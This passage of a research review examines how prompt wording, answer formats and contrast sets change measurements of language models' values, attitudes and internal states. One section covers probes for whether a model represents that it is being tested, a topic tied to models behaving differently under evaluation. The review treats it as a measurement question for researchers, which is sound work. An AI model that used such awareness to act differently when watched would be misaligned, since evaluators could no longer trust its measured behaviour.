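Hung used one wording for each format, so the study does not measure the effect of paraphrasing. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes asking models World Values Survey questions in 6 to 20 paraphrases each, including "How much does family matter in your life?" Some answers changed depending on whether "God" was capitalised or how "organisation" was spelled. The models also gave more weight to "somewhat important" than to "moderately important", and gave "rather important" less weight regardless of its meaning. Since "Rather important" is the survey's second option on the family question, a low share for it may partly reflect the wording.

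Changing the answer scale can even reverse an answer. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), researchers asked GPT-4o-mini whether one business model was better than another. It almost always answered "No" to a yes-or-no question, but leaned towards "Yes" on a five-point scale and when asked for a probability. Wording affects some tasks less. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that prompt wording moderately affected how models described their own values but hardly changed their decisions in concrete situations. Wording may have less effect when a situation involves specific actions, although decisions that are stable in one format may not match answers in another.

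### Ratings, choices and free writing

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (August 2026) tested that match directly in *STONIC*. They gave 35 setups of open models 5,144 situations, such as everyday dilemmas and conflicts over the use of AI. The models rated ready-made responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them in both orders, and wrote their own answers without seeing any options.

Only 17 setups gave enough usable answers to compare ratings with choices. In 10 of them, the ratings predicted the choices well enough to pass all the study's checks. In a typical setup among those 10, the model chose the response it had rated higher about 73 per cent of the time, with tied ratings counted as half a match.

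To include the free writing in the comparison, the researchers used other models to score each answer for ten basic values, such as security and benevolence. They then compared the rankings of these values across tasks. The median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free writing, and 0.43 between ratings and free writing. In one situation, about divorce, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to "Focus on personal growth and building a support network", but picked a different response in all eight of its comparisons and recommended a divorce lawyer when writing freely.

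No setup met the study's conditions for concluding that the tasks reveal one shared set of values. This does not prove that no shared set exists, because the main scoring method found no value in almost half of the free answers. The scoring may also partly explain why the correlations with free writing were weaker.

A correlation of 0.73 is compatible with Hung's low coefficient, which covers only the differences between models. Ratings and choices can agree within a model because of judgements that nearly all models share, such as preferring an honest response to a cruel one. Two formats can therefore give similar results on which response is better but different results on which model favours honesty most.

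### Thirty-six wordings of one contrast

Probes also depend on wording, because a researcher has to choose the texts that represent each side of a contrast. Noël measured the effect of this choice in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (August 2026), using probes meant to detect whether a model represents that it is being tested. Such a representation is not an attitude, so the study is relevant here only for what it shows about the method.

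Noël wrote six introductions that announce a test and six that describe ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and followed them with identical tasks. For each pair, Noël computed a direction as the difference between the mean hidden states under the two introductions. The direction's score was the distance between 0.5 and its AUC on 400 separate texts, at the best layer. Earlier researchers had used such scores to study whether larger models are more aware of being tested.

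The table gives the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three of the pairs. All three pairs use the same announcement of a test and differ only in how they describe ordinary use.

| Ordinary use described as | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.94 |
| A service answering an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
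| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Awareness of testing appears to rise with model size in the first row and fall in the last. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative, ranging from −0.99 to 0.94. Two research groups had published opposite trends, and both fall within this range.

A correlation based on four points is unreliable, so Noël refitted each trend on each half of the 400 texts separately. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.776, so a given wording tends to produce much the same trend each time. The directions also depended on the wording. Two directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.37 for directions from different wordings.

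Differences between models accounted for 0.8 per cent of the variance in the scores, and the coefficient for a single wording was 0.018. Unlimited wordings would raise the coefficient to 0.541, but unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, because the main problem is that a change of wording affects different models differently. Noël estimates that about nine wordings would reach 0.80 if the models differed as much as published scores imply. With the differences Noël measured, no number of wordings would reach that level without more test items.

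The model's share may be tiny partly because the four sizes of one model family are much alike. The share was 3.2 per cent in Qwen3 and 13.1 per cent in OLMo-2, two other families. Within each of these families, the trend with size was still positive in some cases and negative in others.

Noël also wrote 12 versions of the processing steps, all consistent with one published description. They differed in details the description left open, such as which layers to search and how to mark line breaks. In an analysis that included these choices, they accounted for 27.5 per cent of the variance.

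### From awareness of testing to attitudes

Attitude researchers often use the same difference of means and must also choose which texts to contrast. To find a direction that represents support for a carbon tax, they could contrast instructions to support and oppose the tax, speeches by politicians on each side, or short statements written by another model. The method does not determine which contrast is right, and researchers who try only one cannot tell how much the choice affected their results.

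However, Noël's finding that more items barely help depends on how the contrast was built. Every text on one side had the same introduction, so adding tasks added no new wording. Noël also examined another group's contrast set, in which the wording varied from text to text. There, the direction from a single text had a cosine of only 0.138 with the direction from the full set, compared with 0.9925 in Noël's own design. More texts help in a set like that because each brings new wording. Tam's 190,491 tweets come from many authors, so a measurement based on them should depend less on any single phrase, though the tweets still reflect how politicians write on one website.

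The texts in Noël's study were also a poor test, because a simple word-counting classifier could separate the two groups with an AUC of 0.993. Directions built from shuffled labels reached between 70 and 116 per cent of the scores in one published study. When a meaningless direction scores so close to a real one, small effects of wording can easily change the models' ranking. An attitude probe that clearly beats such a control may give more stable results.

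Noël's result casts the most doubt on comparisons between models, such as a claim that larger models represent party more clearly. It casts less doubt on a probe that sorts texts within one model, because the probe's direction can change a lot and still leave most texts on the correct side. Pradhan and colleagues' probes, for example, worked across three kinds of request.

Chetvergov and colleagues trained probes for values on one collection of situations and tested them on another, using hidden states recorded as the model wrote its answer. The typical correlation with the true values was 0.773 above a shuffled-label baseline for ratings and 0.263 above it for values in free writing. For choices, accuracy was 0.121 below the baseline. The collections differ in subject as well as wording, so wording alone may not explain the failure on choices, but a probe that works on one set of questions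 cannot be trusted on another without a test.

### Comparing the two variance figures

Hung's 87.6 per cent and Noël's 0.8 per cent are shares of different totals, so they don't show whether probes depend on wording more than answers do. Hung's figure, which leaves 12.4 per cent for the model, is a share of only the two components that distinguish models. Noël's is a share of all the variance, of which the model accounts for less than 1 per cent.

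Hung's and Noël's figures are not comparable even with the same denominator. Hung's model × outcome component, 2.7 per cent of the total, measures differences between models' profiles across outcomes. Noël's 0.8 per cent measures overall differences between models, which Hung's standardisation sets to zero.

Noël's results can also be expressed in the same form as Hung's. With one wording and unlimited items, the coefficient reduces to V(model) / (V(model) + V(model × wording)), which Noël puts at 0.021. The interaction therefore makes up 97.9 per cent of those two components, compared with 87.6 per cent in Hung's results. The two figures still aren't directly comparable, because Hung compared five companies' models across formats that set different tasks, while Noël compared four sizes of one model and changed only an introduction. A fair comparison would use answers and probe readings from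 the same models, on the same topics and with the same wordings.

### When the question changes the state

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) took both kinds of measurement in the same conversations. They studied four affective states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. These names refer to directions in the models' hidden states, and the researchers take no position on whether models have feelings. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user.

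After each reply, the researchers asked the model a question such as "rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9". They calculated the rating from the probabilities of the ten digits, then removed the question so it could not affect later turns. They read the probe over the reply before the question, and again at the token where the model was about to give its rating. As a control, they read the probe at the matching token after the user's real next message.

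The rating question moved the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the control. A question about the length of the last reply, with no mention of feelings, moved it just as far. Four other questions had similar effects, and on average all six moved each probe's score in the same direction.

The hidden state may have moved because the model was about to output a digit, rather than because anything like its wellbeing had changed. All six questions required a reply with only a number, while the control token began an ordinary reply. The scores varied only about a fifth as much after the question as at the control token, which is consistent with the format largely determining the hidden state. Asking the same questions but requesting an answer in a sentence would help separate the two explanations.

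The probe's readings matched the ratings much better after the question than before it. The researchers tested 32 combinations of model and state. Before the question, the association was positive and significant in 13 combinations, and in these the probe explained an average of 2.0 per cent of the variance in the ratings. After the question, it was positive and significant in 19, and the average was 13.6 per cent. These averages cover different combinations, but across all 32 the average also rose, from 1.0 to 8.4 per cent.

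The model computes its rating from the same token where the later reading is taken, so the hidden state there may already contain the number it is about to give. The improvement therefore doesn't make the later reading a better measure of the model's state during the conversation. The match was also specific to the question. After the question about length, the probe's score was only weakly related to the happiness rating.

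Steering experiments supported the same conclusion. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, steering the activations only before the question barely changed the ratings of three of the four states. Steering them from the question onwards had 68 to 104 per cent of the effect of steering them throughout. Asking the model how it had felt while writing its last reply, instead of how it felt now, only slightly strengthened the link between its rating and its earlier state.

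Martorell and Bianchi used one wording of each question, so they measured the effect of asking a question but not of rewording it. They also built the probe for each state, such as being happy or sad, from a single pair of instructions, and Noël found that this kind of choice could change a direction. In other checks, steering along the probes changed replies as expected, and in 31 of 32 cases the scores rose clearly when new instructions asked for more of the state.

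### Which wording effects each measurement shares

Later words cannot change an earlier hidden state, so the position of a reading is decisive.

| What the researcher words | Answers | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| The topic | Affected | Affected |
| The request for a rating, choice or free answer | Affected | Affected only if the reading comes after the request |
| The answer options and their order | Affected | Affected only if the reading comes after the options |
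| The contrast set | Not used | Affected |

Martorell and Bianchi could read a state such as wellbeing before asking about it, because the conversation was already under way. To read an attitude to a policy, the researcher first has to name the policy in the prompt. Taking the reading after "a carbon tax" and before any request to rate it avoids the effects of the rating scale. But "a carbon tax", "a price on pollution" and "a tax on fuel" may still produce different scores, and so may different contrast sets. To cover both, the researcher has to test several names for the policy with each of several contrast sets and report every score.
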